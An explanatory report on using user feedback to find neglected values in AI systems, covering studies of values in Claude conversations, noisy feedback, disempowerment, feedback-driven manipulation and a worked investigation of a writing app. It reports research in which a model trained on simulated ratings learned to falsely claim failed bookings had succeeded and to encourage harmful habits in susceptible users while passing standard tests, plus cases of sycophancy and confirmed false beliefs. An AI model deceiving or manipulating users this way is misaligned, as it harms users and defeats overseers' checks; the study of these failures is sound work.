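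Setting aside the familiar concerns would work better with individual complaints than with lists of topic words. Suppose the writing app's company uses a language model to sort its complaints into accuracy, price, privacy, speed and harmful content, and tells it to leave out any that don't clearly fit. The cover letter complaint would go into the leftover pile, ideally along with the one about emails that all sound the same. Much of that pile would be spam or too vague to use. But it would be far smaller than the full set of feedback, so people could read a good part of it in full and look for complaints that belong together.

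The company would also have to read some of the complaints the model did classify. The model might put the cover letter complaint under accuracy because the app had not followed the request to fix only the grammar. That label is reasonable, but it would keep the complaint out of the leftover pile.

### Comparing users' values with the model's

All these methods start from complaints or reviews, but people also express values while using a chatbot. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter may say it should sound natural but never give feedback on the result. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that researchers at Anthropic developed to search conversations for such values. They began with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended substantially on interpretation rather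 than facts.

A Claude model then read each conversation and listed the values in Claude's answers, whether stated or implied, without a preset list to choose from. If a user complained that their job did not match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the model might record "personal agency". It also recorded users' values but, to protect their privacy, only those they had stated outright. People who checked a sample of the results judged them accurate 98.8% of the time.

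The analysis produced 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users. The researchers grouped Claude's values into 266 small clusters, then 26 larger ones, and finally five broad types: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. The detail helps to find neglected values because a broad category can hide important differences. For example, autonomy appeared as "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in education, and a system could respect one but not the other.

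Claude's most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). The most common value among users was authenticity (3.8%), which came up most often in marketing, fiction and career materials. So real users do state the concern in the invented complaint.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Claude's include implied values and the users' include only stated ones. This makes Claude's values look more common, so a higher percentage for helpfulness doesn't show that Claude cares about it more than users do. It is fairer to compare how often Claude expresses a value when users have said it matters to them with how often it does so when they haven't.

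Huang and colleagues used a standard statistic for comparisons of this kind. It measures how far the number of conversations containing both values differs from what one would expect if the two were unrelated. Suppose that in 100,000 conversations with the writing app, users ask to sound authentic in 2,000, and the app's answers show concern for authenticity in 10,000. If the two were unrelated, they should coincide in 2% of the 10,000, or 200 conversations. Suppose they actually coincide in only 120:

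(120 − 200) / √(200 × 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ −6.0

The 0.98 and 0.90 are the shares of conversations without each value. Huang and colleagues treated results above 4.33 or below −4.33 as significant, a threshold that allows for their large number of comparisons. A result of −6.0 would therefore suggest that the app shows less concern for authenticity when people ask for it.

They did not use the statistic to search for neglected values, and for authenticity they found the opposite of neglect. Claude's answers tended to show authenticity when users said they valued it. But an organisation could calculate the statistic for every value that users state and investigate the ones with strongly negative results.

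Some of those results would reflect good behaviour. When users expressed values like "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", Claude often resisted them, usually because the users wanted harmful or unethical content. Agreement can also be a bad sign. In conversations where Claude supported the user's values, it expressed the same value as the user about 20% of the time, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was appropriate or sycophantic.

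The method also records the values an answer expresses, which may differ from what the answer achieves. If the writing app replaced every sentence but claimed to have kept the user's "authentic voice", a model reading the conversation might still record authenticity as one of the values expressed. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that using Claude to judge Claude may bias the results, because its training may incline it to find helpful behaviour.

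Privacy protection can also hide neglected values. The researchers removed any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so that nobody could identify the people involved. This precaution is sensible, but it may remove a new concern that few users have raised yet. Rare values in Claude's own answers were useful, however. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which appeared in a few conversations, led the researchers to possible *jailbreaks*, or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. They passed these on to Anthropic's safety teams.

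### Describing what preference data reward

Ratings and preference data are harder to search because they rarely include reasons. Counting topics, as *Value Imprint* did, also does not show which way training on the data shifts a model's behaviour. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues (2025) address this by describing in words what kinds of response people preferred.

The simplest analysis has two stages. First, a model compares many pairs of answers and proposes ways they differ, such as "gives more examples" or "changes more of the user's wording". Analysts then check whether each difference predicts which answer people chose in pairs the model was not given.

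Suppose the writing app's company has 1,000 pairs of answers in which one answer changes more of the user's wording than the other. If raters preferred the heavier rewrite in 640 of them, training on this data would probably make the app rewrite more. The heavier rewrites might also have contained fewer mistakes, so the company should check whether the preference remains when both answers are equally correct. If it does, the preference of these raters, who would never have to sign the letters, is a likely cause of the cover letter complaint.

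This kind of analysis can find a harmful preference before anyone complains about it, but only if the answers being compared differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair rewrote the whole letter, raters could not choose one that preserved the user's voice, and the data would contain no sign that anyone wanted one.

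## How far can user feedback be trusted?

Companies can train a model on user feedback automatically or have people read it to look for problems, and both uses depend on the feedback being reasonably reliable. A complaint may be mistaken or express a wish that nobody else shares, and a thumbs-up may come from someone whom the answer will hurt. Researchers have argued most about whether feedback is too noisy to improve a model. For finding neglected values, the more serious problems are that people may approve of answers that will hurt them and that some people's views are missing from the feedback.

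### The dispute over noise

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, argued that naturally occurring feedback is hard to learn from. They used two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare anonymous models, and WildChat from a service that offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the conversation logs. In 109 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

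To test whether the content of a complaint helps, researchers took requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer each one twice. For one answer it was given the request, the failed answer and the complaint, and for the other only the request. A reward model then compared the new answers. On LMSYS, the answer written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't.

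Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the new answers. Training on the answers written using users' complaints, instead of those written from scratch, raised scores in three of four settings on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it lowered scores in all four, in the worst case to 31.8 instead of 51.7. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

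Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to thank a model for going along with something it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers were responses to jailbreak attempts. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some of these responses.

Some of the noise may have come from the researchers' use of GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in larger samples. When they checked it against their own labels for whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of the actual feedback. The training data therefore probably included many messages that weren't complaints.

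In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the fault lies mainly in how researchers evaluate the results. They first had a model insert four kinds of mistake into answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, maths and logic. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became a command to delete every account. Two models, including the one that had inserted the mistakes, then tried to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment on how to fix them.

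The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 95.6% of the answers with the comment and 86.3% without it. The comment raised the repair rate of the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by more than 30 percentage points. In a smaller test, telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised the rate by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,000 examples of negative feedback from real conversations. Seeing the feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model, and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Yet when an LLM judge compared the answers, it preferred the one written without feedback more than half the time for both models. When only the answer written with feedback had resolved the issue, the judge chose that answer in 34% of 215 cases for the large model and 54% of 274 for the small one.

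Their explanation is that a model has trouble recognising a correction it could not have made itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged planted errors, it was right 88% of the time about those it could repair unaided and 72% of the time about those it could repair only with feedback. The judges also seemed to reward polish over substance. If this is right, Liu and colleagues may have underestimated the value of feedback, because they used a reward model and an LLM judge to score their results.

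### How much the reply establishes

The results for real conversations depend on a separate check, in which an LLM labelled whether each new answer had resolved the issue. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared these labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for the 63 examples of real feedback.

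Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, because it discounts agreement that could be due to chance. If the judge and the people each called half the answers resolved, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on 62% of them. If each called 90% resolved, the same kappa would mean that they agreed on about 86%, but most of that agreement could be due to chance.

Either way, the figures of 70% and 89%, or 26% and 53%, are rough estimates. Feedback probably did help, since it also helped with the planted errors, where the check was reliable. The doubtful check weakens the claim about biased judges more, because it also selected the 215 and 274 cases. In some of them, the answer written without feedback may have fixed the issue, and then the judge was not wrong to prefer it. The planted errors are better evidence, because the judge chose the repaired answer in 81% of cases for the small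 model but only 55% for the large one, a poor result when the other answer contains a known mistake.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train a model on the feedback, so they have not shown that it would improve one. Their real examples exclude much of the feedback that might concern values. Before the test, a model removed any feedback that should not apply to everyone asking the same question, which left 47.9%. They wanted to exclude cases such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and later saying that it should be vegan. This filter makes sense for a study of mistakes, but one like it could easily discard the complaint that a cover letter "doesn't sound like me", and it might treat a moral objection to eating meat as a matter of taste.

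One remedy for judges that overlook corrections is to tell them what the user wanted. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, extracted users' expectations from their follow-up messages, kept only the clear and actionable ones, and asked GPT-4o to score answers against them. On 283 expectations, its scores agreed fairly well with people's (kappa = 0.626).

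The judge that reached only 0.24 also had the users' feedback, so supplying it is not always enough. The difference may be that real users often say only that something is wrong. A comment like "no, that's bad" gives a judge little to check, whereas it can check whether a recipe is vegan.

How much the noise matters also depends on how a company uses the feedback. If four in ten flagged messages aren't complaints, a person reading them can skip those, but an automatic training procedure will learn from them. So Liu and colleagues' results are a good reason not to train directly on whatever users say, but feedback this noisy can still be worth reading.

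### When people approve of what harms them

Complaints won't reveal harm to people who are pleased with the system. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, looked for conversations in which Claude might *disempower* people, that is, leave them with false beliefs, replace their value judgements with its own, or lead them to act against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using a Claude model to rate each conversation.

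Of 1.5 million conversations analysed from one week in December 2025, 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300, showed severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three severe kinds. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

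Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Ratings fell well below average if users seemed to have adopted judgements or taken actions that weren't really their own. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs because of Claude still gave above-average ratings.

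The drop in ratings is less informative than it looks, because the researchers identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The continued approval from people with false beliefs is more worrying, because people who do not know they have been misled have no reason to complain, however long the company waits for feedback.

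The study doesn't show that people prefer disempowering answers to better ones, because nobody saw how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and each rating covered a whole conversation rather than a single answer. The subject matter probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers found the same pattern across topics. They accept that some people may want to defer to an AI, and deferring is not always harmful.

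They propose training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, and having the assistant check in with users from time to time. They tested neither proposal, but they did test whether an ordinary preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would correct the problem. They used it to select the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The preference model therefore lacked the strong bias found in the raw ratings, but developers can't count on it to reduce disempowerment.

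### What models can learn from approval

Several months before OpenAI added user ratings to GPT‑4o's reward signals, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how badly training on such ratings could go in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. These users wanted therapy, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, or answers to political questions.

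The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. In the booking conversations, for example, its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers also tried making only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

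Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in examples from safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured. They also had an LLM judge remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of making them.

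No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers describe their setup for advice about risky actions as unrealistic. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce a model that identifies and exploits a susceptible minority of users, but it does not show that this has happened in a product. OpenAI's GPT‑4o update is evidence that similar training can make a real product more flattering, though OpenAI did not report that the updated model singled out vulnerable users.

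Meta has since described a more cautious use of ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. User signals were noisy even after heavy filtering, so Meta took its main reward signal from trained annotators. It used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but only to select training examples.

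A reward model trained on user conversations rated the twelfth version of Meta's model better in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement fell when Meta tried that version on real users. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised the model too heavily for the reward model's ratings. They decided to keep that percentage below 65% in future, and to treat a large disagreement between this reward model and a second one, trained on internal conversations, as a warning. Engagement rose again with the next three versions.

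Three versions are not much evidence that the limit was responsible. More importantly, Meta judged success by engagement, so its safeguard can catch a reward model that mispredicts what keeps people chatting, but not one that rewards flattery because flattery does keep them chatting.

Williams and colleagues called for tests specifically for this kind of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one attempt, a set of experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed, with real stakes attached to some decisions. These measures don't depend on whether people enjoyed the conversation. But if only 2% of people are susceptible, an experiment with 1,000 participants would include about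 20 of them, and an average over everyone could easily hide the effect on them.

### Who rates, who leaves, and who never had a button

Users choose whether to rate a conversation. Anthropic warns that those who do may not be typical of Claude's users, and that their ratings probably overrepresent unusually good and bad conversations.

Self-selection can also create false trends. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic can't tell why. People may have had fewer basic failures to report as models improved. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations, or 5%, have disempowering potential. If a better model eliminates 400 ratings about simple errors, the same 50 conversations make up 8.3% of the remaining 600.

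The usual remedy is to study a random sample of all conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did to estimate how common disempowering potential was. They couldn't do the same for the trend, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Outside researchers have a harder task because public collections of chats, according to Anthropic, lean towards casual use. The evidence in the dispute about noise comes from such collections. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on Claude usage data. That gives researchers a better sample of current users, but they can't learn much from it about people who have left.

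Someone who acts on bad advice may only realise it weeks later and may never reopen the conversation to say so, so Sharma and colleagues treat their counts of actual harm as a lower limit. Measures based on continued use can count trouble as success. Meta treated a reply to an AI character within ten minutes as a sign that the user was engaged and satisfied. But in the MonitrLLM pilot, where students used AI for homework, they more often reported failure in conversations where they had sent follow-up messages. The two settings differ, but people also reply quickly to AI characters when they are upset.

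Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations. A company could also write to people who have stopped using the product and ask what happened, though those who left angry or ashamed may not answer. These proposals are reasonable, but they have not yet produced evidence about how much harm goes undetected by user ratings.

An AI system can harm people who don't use it. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. If Claude tells a user that their partner is clearly a narcissist, the partner can't give feedback on that response.

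*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides experimental evidence that users can approve of answers that go against another person's interests. People who received sycophantic answers about a personal conflict thought the answers were better, trusted the AI more, and were more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

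A test based only on ratings would have favoured the sycophantic answers in the experiment. This suggests a partial remedy: measuring likely effects on other people as well as the user's satisfaction. For example, a developer could compare two versions of a model by asking test users how willing they are to make up with the other person. This would measure their intentions rather than what they went on to do, and some relationships are better left unrepaired. A developer who can measure the effect also might not be able to remove it.

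### Organised campaigns

People can also give feedback strategically. Williams and colleagues mention users who reward harmful behaviour because they want more of it. The jailbreakers who praised models in LMSYS did something similar, even if they weren't working together.

A coordinated group can have a much larger effect. Suppose a chatbot with 100,000 users gets 10,000 ratings a month, 80% of them positive. If 500 users protest a new policy by adding four thumbs-down each, the share of positive ratings falls to 67%, although the protesters are 0.5% of users. A random survey of 1,000 users would include only about five of them.

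A random survey is a good check on how widespread a concern is. Companies can also limit how much any one account contributes. Meta used a similar limit when it selected conversations for training, capping each AI character at 3% of the sample regardless of the character's popularity. Meta did this to get variety rather than to guard against campaigns, and there is little public evidence of how well such limits work against people determined to get round them.

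A complaint may still be true when a campaign has inflated the number of people making it. An association of disabled students might ask all its members to report that a chatbot gives travel advice they can't use. Software that looks for coordinated behaviour could flag their reports as manipulation and discard them. The company should ignore the size of the surge and check whether the advice is unusable.

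### How approval can rise while people are harmed

Several of these distortions can occur together. Imagine an advice chatbot with 100,000 users, of whom 2,000 depend on it for decisions about their relationships. One user in ten rates a conversation each month. The company releases a more agreeable version, and the ratings change as follows:

| Users | Ratings | Thumbs-up before | Thumbs-up after |
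|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent users | 200 | 120 (60%) | 180 (90%) |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 7,840 (80%) | 8,036 (82%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,960 (79.6%) | 8,216 (82.2%) |

Suppose that under the old version, 100 of the dependent users broke off a relationship each month on the chatbot's advice and later regretted it. Under the new version, 300 do. Most of them stop using the chatbot or blame themselves, and only five return to leave a thumbs-down. The company receives nearly 1,800 other thumbs-down that month, so it is unlikely to notice those five.

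Breaking down the results by group would make them more misleading here, though it often helps when an average might hide something. Approval rose by 30 points among the dependent users and by only 2 among everyone else, so an analyst might conclude that the new version worked especially well for the people it was harming.

The company would have to choose which users to survey and ask them a different question later. It could contact them a month after a conversation about a relationship and ask whether they had acted on the advice and were glad they did. A random sample of 1,000 from all users would include about three of the 300 people harmed, compared with one under the old version, a difference too small to notice. A sample of 500 drawn only from the dependent users would include about 75, compared with 25 under the old version, and the increase would be hard to miss even if only half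 of them replied. But this works only if the company can identify the dependent users, includes those who have left, and already suspects that relationship advice is a problem.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, arguing that models should learn what each person wants instead of averaging people's preferences. This could help a minority whose wishes disappear in an average, such as people who want to keep their own voice in a cover letter. It would not help the dependent users in the example, because they reward agreement. The paper acknowledges that a model with detailed knowledge of someone's biases and vulnerabilities could manipulate them more effectively, and could gradually shift their preferences to suit its own objectives. Williams and colleagues' therapy model was already personalised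 in this sense, since it had learned which users would thank it for encouraging a harmful habit.

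## How should an organisation investigate a suspected neglected value?

When feedback raises a suspicion, the organisation has to find out whether the system behaves as people claim, how often, towards whom and why. Companies have little guidance for this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had held workshops on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. They quote a practitioner who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

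Suppose the invented writing app has 100,000 users. Over three months, 200 of them complain that it rewrote text they had only wanted it to correct. Of these 200, 36 had said at sign-up that English is their second language. Second-language writers make up 10% of users, so one would expect about 20. The company suspects that the app takes away people's own voice, and does this more to second-language writers.

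The inquiry could go through seven steps. The roles are suggestions, and in a small company one person might hold several of them.

| Step | Who is responsible | What would end the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Sort complaints by severity | Feedback analyst | The complaints are spam, or belong to an inquiry already under way |
| Reproduce the behaviour | Engineer | A fault explains every complaint, and fixing it stops the behaviour |
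| Count cases | Data scientist | The behaviour is both rare and harmless |
| Look for affected groups | Data scientist, with a privacy officer | Nothing: if no group is worse off, the general complaint remains |
| Interview users | User researcher | People turn out to want what the app does |
| Test rival explanations | Someone from outside the product team | One of them accounts for all the evidence |
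| Record the conclusion | The person in charge of the inquiry | The record goes to whoever decides what to do |

### Sorting by severity

The analyst should sort the complaints by how serious the consequences could be before anyone counts them. Most of the 200 are about emails and cover letters that came out too stiff. But suppose one comes from an asylum seeker whose statement said police officers had threatened her. The app changed this to say she had felt unsafe around them, and only her lawyer noticed. An investigator should look at that report the same day, even if the app's average user rating is 4.8 out of 5.

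The average mostly reflects emails, so it provides little information about asylum statements. Industry practitioners seem to agree that a few reports of a problem can matter more than many favourable ones. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. All had tried *user-engaged auditing*, asking users to look for harmful behaviour in an AI system. One explained that in ordinary rating tasks, a team would discard a rater who always contradicted everyone else, but in an audit for bias, that rater may be the only person able to see the problem.

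A few reports of harm should outweigh a good average if the harm is serious or hard to undo, someone has confirmed that the system did what the reports describe, and the same thing could happen to other people. The asylum statement meets all three conditions. However, a company that redesigned its product after every alarming report could easily make it worse for everyone else, so the evidence it needs should depend on how drastic the response is. One confirmed report is enough to justify a warning on legal documents, but removing the rewriting feature would require more evidence.

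### Reproducing the behaviour

An engineer next tries to reproduce the problem, using the same text, settings and version of the app. One attempt is not enough, because language models can answer the same request differently each time. If the app distorts a particular sentence 5% of the time, the engineer would have to run that sentence 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the distortion at least once.

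Staff may also be using a different product from the one their customers have. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an investigation in spring 2026, after users complained that its programming tool had got worse. At first, neither employees' own use of the tool nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problem. Anthropic eventually found three causes:

- *A trade-off.* On March 4 it had lowered the tool's default level of reasoning, to shorten long delays. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they would rather have the more intelligent answers.
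- *A bug.* From March 26, the tool was supposed to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for an hour. Instead it kept clearing it on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. An unrelated internal experiment and a change to the display had helped to hide the bug from staff, and confirming the cause took more than a week.
- *A side effect.* On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Its tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did, using a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

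These complaints were mostly about competence, but the case is a useful model for investigating values. One stream of complaints had three causes that started on different dates and affected different users, so their combined effects looked like random variation. An engineer who stopped after finding the bug would have missed a decision that users disagreed with.

What a company tells people while it investigates also matters. Some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses to their complaints, according to Fortune (2026). A company can say that it is looking into a problem without conceding that the complaints are right.

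An organisation should not end an investigation only because it cannot reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier set of faults, including one that sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word. Engineers confirmed this fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. They reversed the change that caused it on both models. The evidence for Sonnet 4 was weak, but it was enough because a recent change is easy to undo.

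### From separate complaints to a pattern

A company could answer all 200 complaints and never notice that 36 came from second-language writers. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting system to prevent this. People affected by an AI system report specific experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the AI system behaves, and certain results lead to action. The administrator might be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body.

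Dai and colleagues compare two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints on to banks, which must respond to each one. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, exists to find patterns. Its staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, which has led to the discovery of several real side effects.

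The comparison is suggestive, but the two databases also differ in subject and in their agencies' powers. The more practical lesson is to decide in advance which pattern would lead to action, because otherwise the company may act only on problems that attract attention. Dai and colleagues suspect that OpenAI responded so decisively to sycophancy partly because screenshots of it spread well on Twitter, where likes and reposts showed how many people agreed. An altered asylum statement would probably spread less, because it isn't funny and its author wouldn't want to post it.

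### Is one group worse off?

If second-language writers were no more likely than anyone else to appear among the 200 complaints, there would be 200 × 0.10 = 20 of them on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much this number would vary by chance, is √(200 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 4.24. The actual number, 36, is therefore (36 − 20) / 4.24 ≈ 3.8 standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would produce 36 or more about once in 2,500 times.

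This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the app treats second-language writers worse. They may simply complain more. Suppose that the app spoils the work of 2% of users in both groups:

| | Users | Affected (2%) | Share of affected who report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | 10,000 | 200 | 18% | 36 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 1,800 | 9.1% | 164 |

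The harm is equally common in both groups, but second-language writers are about twice as likely to report it, which accounts for all of their excess reports.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how to reason about this without knowing exactly how often people report. Second-language writers file 18% of reports and make up 10% of users, so their reports are 1.8 times as common as the average user's. Let *b* be the number of reports per harmed person among second-language writers, divided by the same figure for all users. Then:

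relative risk = 1.8 / *b*

The relative risk is how common the harm is among second-language writers compared with users as a whole. If these writers report harm 1.25 times as readily as the average user, their risk is 1.44 times the average. If they report it 1.8 times as readily as the average user, which is about twice as readily as everyone else, their risk is no higher than average.

The bias could also go the other way, because people who are less confident in English may not notice that the app has changed their meaning, or may assume its version is better. If they report only 0.6 times as readily as average, their risk is three times the average. With only 200 reports, the true figure behind the 1.8 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.3.

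The company could also compare the reports with the wrong total. If second-language writers use the app more, they might make up 10% of users but 18% of the letters it edits. The company would then expect 36 reports from them, which is the number it received. The risk per letter would be the same for everyone, but second-language writers would still suffer more harm per person.

The best way to settle the matter is to measure the harm without relying on complaints. The company could pay 400 second-language writers and 400 other people to write one letter each on the same topics, run the letters through the app, and have reviewers check whether it changed their meaning. If it changed the meaning of 48 letters by second-language writers (12%) and 20 by the others (5%), the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors. Differences in willingness to complain could not explain that gap, and the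 reviewers would also catch changes that the writers had missed.

### Why repeated checks need a different test

The figure of 3.8 standard deviations assumes that the company looked at its data once, after exactly 200 reports. In practice, an analyst would probably look every week and raise the alarm as soon as the numbers seemed high. Each look is another chance to be misled by a random run of reports. With a standard test that gives false alarms 5% of the time, checking ten times as reports come in raises the risk of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and an analyst who kept checking forever would be certain to get one.

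A *sequential test* keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% however often anyone checks the reports. Dai and colleagues adapt two kinds. The simpler one counts a group's reports and sets a higher threshold than an ordinary test. After 200 reports, a single check would require about 28 from second-language writers, while the sequential test requires 37, so the 36 received fall just short. If second-language writers kept filing 18% of reports, the test would raise the alarm after about 220. These figures are for an approximate version of the test. A stricter version with a full guarantee would require 48 of the first 200.

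The other test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler stakes a tenth of their money on each new report coming from a second-language writer, at odds of nine to one. If second-language writers file 10% of reports, these odds are fair, so the gambler shouldn't expect to get richer and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. Each report from a second-language writer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.9, and each other report multiplies it by 0.9. After 36 of the first kind and 164 of the second, the gambler has 1.9³⁶ × 0.9¹⁶⁴ ≈ 340 times the starting money, far above the threshold of 20.

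Dai and colleagues' own version adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive, so its result would depend on the order of the reports. But the example shows that two valid tests can disagree about the same data. The company should choose its test before looking at the data, so that it can't pick the test that gives the answer it prefers.

It should also decide in advance how much over-reporting to allow for. If it assumes that second-language writers might report 1.5 times as readily as average, it should expect 30 reports from them even if the app treats everyone alike. 36 reports would then be only about 1.2 standard deviations above that, and neither test would come close to flagging a problem.

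Dai and colleagues tried their method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, using a threshold meant to allow for incorrect reports at up to twice the average reporting rate. Depending on the test, the method would have identified men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between late February and late March 2021. Early case reports from doctors had not made clear that the problem was concentrated in young men.

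The researchers had the advantage of already knowing to look for myocarditis, and they had good vaccination figures for estimating the size of each group. The company behind the writing app knows which of its users are second-language writers only because it asked at sign-up.

### Reading conversations without invading privacy

Investigating a complaint usually means reading what the user wrote. In the 2025 case, Anthropic's privacy controls limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. The controls protected users but kept engineers from examining some of the conversations they needed to find the bugs.

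Removing names is not always enough to keep people anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and activity details in an incident report can identify someone. A second-language writer's asylum statement is an extreme example, since its facts may identify the writer, who may be in danger.

Companies also need information about their users to find out which of them are worse off. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, all of whom had trouble getting demographic information because of privacy or legal concerns. One team tried to combine several characteristics and ended up with too many possible groups to manage. Smaller groups also give users less privacy. If the company divided its 36 complainants by first language and occupation, some groups would contain a single person.

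The simplest solution is to ask people who complain for permission to read the relevant text, and to let them remove parts first. For everyone else, software could report only totals, such as how often the app changes more than half of a letter. Totals give less detail, but they can show whether the complaints are typical. The 800 paid letters avoid the problem, though people may write differently when their asylum claim doesn't depend on the letter.

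### Interviews and rival explanations

By now the company may know that the app changes second-language writers' meaning more often than other writers', but not whether they mind. Some may want their letters to sound as if a native speaker wrote them. Others may feel that the app has removed their own voice. A researcher should interview people who complained and people who didn't, and ask them to go through a letter and say what they would keep.

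Leading questions can prompt users to repeat the team's own suspicions. A practitioner interviewed by Deng and colleagues worried that asking users whether an answer was biased against a particular group would itself bias them. An open request such as "Tell me about this change" is therefore a better opening than "Did the app disrespect your voice?"

Somebody outside the product team should then try to explain the complaints in other ways:

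- *A fault.* An update may have broken the setting that limits the app to grammar. If so, complaints should have begun after the update, and the previous version should not behave in this way.
- *A misunderstanding.* People may have pressed "Polish" thinking that it only corrected mistakes. A clearer label might then be enough, but the company should still ask why it chose a word that second-language writers were more likely to misread.
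- *A campaign.* Reports that arrive together, use the same wording or come from new accounts may be coordinated. Their number then means little, but any case that an engineer has reproduced still counts.

More than one explanation can be true. A broken setting might account for 120 of the 200 complaints and leave 80 from people who used the app as intended. The company should then keep investigating those 80 and recalculate what share of them came from second-language writers.

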